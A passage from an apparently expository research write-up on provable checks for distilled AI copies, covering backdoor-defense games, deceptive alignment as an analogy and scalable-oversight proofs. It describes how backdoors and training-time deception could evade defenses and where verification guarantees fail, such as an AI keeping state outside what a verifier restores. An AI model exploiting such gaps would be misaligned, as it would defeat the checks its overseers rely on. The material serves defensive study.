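The function g must also be simple, because the argument behind the 1% limit requires about 7,000 queries for each bit of g's description. Westover suggests that "act acceptably" may have a short description even if human values as a whole do not. A rule of 1,000 bits would need 7 million queries. If g were as complex as the smallest R1 student, with 1.5 billion parameters of 16 bits each, it would need about 170 trillion. Learning often takes far fewer examples in practice than such bounds suggest, but the guarantee does not hold with fewer examples.

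If g is a person, the answers are slow and unreliable. A trillion answers at one per second would take over 30,000 years, and a single wrong answer would exclude the true g from B.

The theorem also assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power, because the AI would have to go through 2 to the power 100 million functions, which no computer could do.

Finally, the developers have to keep running the AI they distrust, since it must supply a proof for every input. If it doesn't supply one, they flag the input, which is safe but makes the copy useless. They also lose the main practical benefit of distillation, not having to run the large model. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) introduces proofs of learning that users can check without the prover being online, but these proofs show that a model is good overall, not that a particular answer is right.

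### The backdoor-defense game

Westover adapted the game from one by ARC, the group that Christiano founded. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers a defender who has no AI to help and can't query the reference function.

An attacker chooses an original function from a known class and sets how often each input occurs. One input is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker builds an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

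If the attacker could choose the trigger, they would find two functions that differ on very few inputs and use one of those inputs as the trigger. Either function could be the original, so the defender could only guess which one was.

With a random trigger and unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the function class. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible pattern of answers. For a neural network, d is similar to the number of parameters.

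The defender wins by distilling the suspect function:

1. Train a student on a fairly small random sample of the function's answers.
2. Repeat this many times with new samples.
3. Take a majority vote of the students on the input in question, and flag the input if the vote differs from the function's own answer.

If ε is one in a million, each student can learn from about 200,000 examples with at most a 20% chance that any of them contains an altered answer. With d = 1,000 and enough students, the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. The students recover the original function's answers because they learn its general pattern from examples that usually include no altered answers.

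The ideal learning method in this proof takes far too long to run. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class, the defender can use it to win efficiently.

The reverse isn't always true, and some classes may be easier to defend than to learn. For example, a defender can check a decision tree by counting the tests an input goes through before it reaches an answer. If a tree has 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely, fewer than 0.1% of inputs go through 20 or more tests. A backdoor that affects fewer than one input in a trillion or so can only be reached through a long series of tests, so the defender can flag any input that goes through 20 or more. This defense uses the tree's internal structure without requiring anyone to understand what the tree does.

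Cryptographic results imply that a model's builder can hide faults that no efficient inspection of its weights will reveal, so no efficient defense against such faults exists for small computer circuits in general. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a builder can't do this just by choosing the answers in a training set, and needs more direct control over the model. This gives developers a reason to train the student themselves instead of accepting a finished copy from the AI, though the teacher's answers can still pass on other unwanted traits.

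Westover's theorem does cover small circuits. This doesn't contradict ARC's result, because the person in Westover's setup has two advantages that ARC's defender lacks. They can query the reference function before deployment, and the AI does the searching that would take them too long.

ARC studied the game as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly when it sees signs that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why the voting defense probably wouldn't work on such a model. The model's trigger would depend on careful reasoning about its situation, not on chance. And if ordinary training produced one deceptive model, training new students might produce more. ARC is more hopeful about defenses that detect the mechanism behind the bad behavior, or that use information about how the model was trained.

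### Other proofs with weaker assumptions

Some methods protect people even if an adversary chooses the dangerous input, but they need other assumptions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, depending on the structure of the true function. For example, suppose that function is linear, although no one expects this of good advice. A person who wants the answer for x can then pick a random input r, ask the copy about r and x − r, and add the answers. Each query on its own is random, so a copy that errs on one input in a million gives a wrong result at most about twice in a million tries.

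Other results cover computations that consult people along the way. The usual proof of IP = PSPACE does not work for these because it requires a formula for every step, and no formula exists for human judgment. Westover avoids this problem by recording g's answers before the AI starts counting and by assuming that g belongs to a class of short functions.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) instead assume that the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the human answers wouldn't change the result. If the AI must falsify more than 1% of these answers to fake a result, checking 300 of them at random will catch a false one about 95% of the time. An honest AI needs only a manageable amount of computation.

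*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work further. The verifier saves the AI's state and restores it before each question, so the AI can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. In a small test with a digit classifier in place of the human judges, the verifier consulted the classifier about 76 times, while running the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million consultations. The guarantee fails if the AI can store information outside the state that the verifier restores.

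These proofs work for any input on which the computation is robust, so the dangerous input doesn't have to be random. But the developers must specify the whole procedure, such as how a team of people and assistants divides up its work. The AI has to carry out that procedure for every answer it proves, and people have to check some of its steps. The proofs also don't cover a decision that depends on a single judgment, such as whether one detail makes a plan disastrous.

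A second AI can help if one of the two is honest. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes a way for a person to choose between two models with a single query to the true function. The chosen model's error rate is very likely to be at most slightly higher, in proportion, than the better model's. If one model is perfect, the person will very probably choose a perfect model, even if the other is wrong on just one input out of trillions. This is a much stronger guarantee than random testing gives. But unless the AIs already know something about the models, their work grows exponentially with the length of the input.

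Proofs about averages take much less work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how a model's owner can prove its accuracy or average harmlessness to an auditor who doesn't trust them. To detect a difference of one percentage point, the auditor has to evaluate on the order of 100 outputs instead of 10,000. But a good average does almost nothing to rule out a rare catastrophic answer.

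### Comparison instead of understanding

Westover's rules let the person examine the copy's internals, but the winning strategy never does. The person runs f on each input and compares its output with those of the functions that fit g's outputs. The theorem therefore requires the intended function to be simple, but it doesn't require people to understand the copy or recognize a harmful mechanism inside it.

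The strategy hardly needs the copy. If the AI can prove that more than 99% of B agrees with f on an input, it could instead prove that more than 99% of B answers "safe", which would give the person the answer without running f. In effect, the person learns g again with the AI's help and uses the result to check the copy.

The theorem's protection comes from comparing answers and flagging disagreements, and it works even if nobody understands the copy. The theorem doesn't certify f as a whole. f may still have faults on other inputs, so the person has to keep checking it for as long as they use it.
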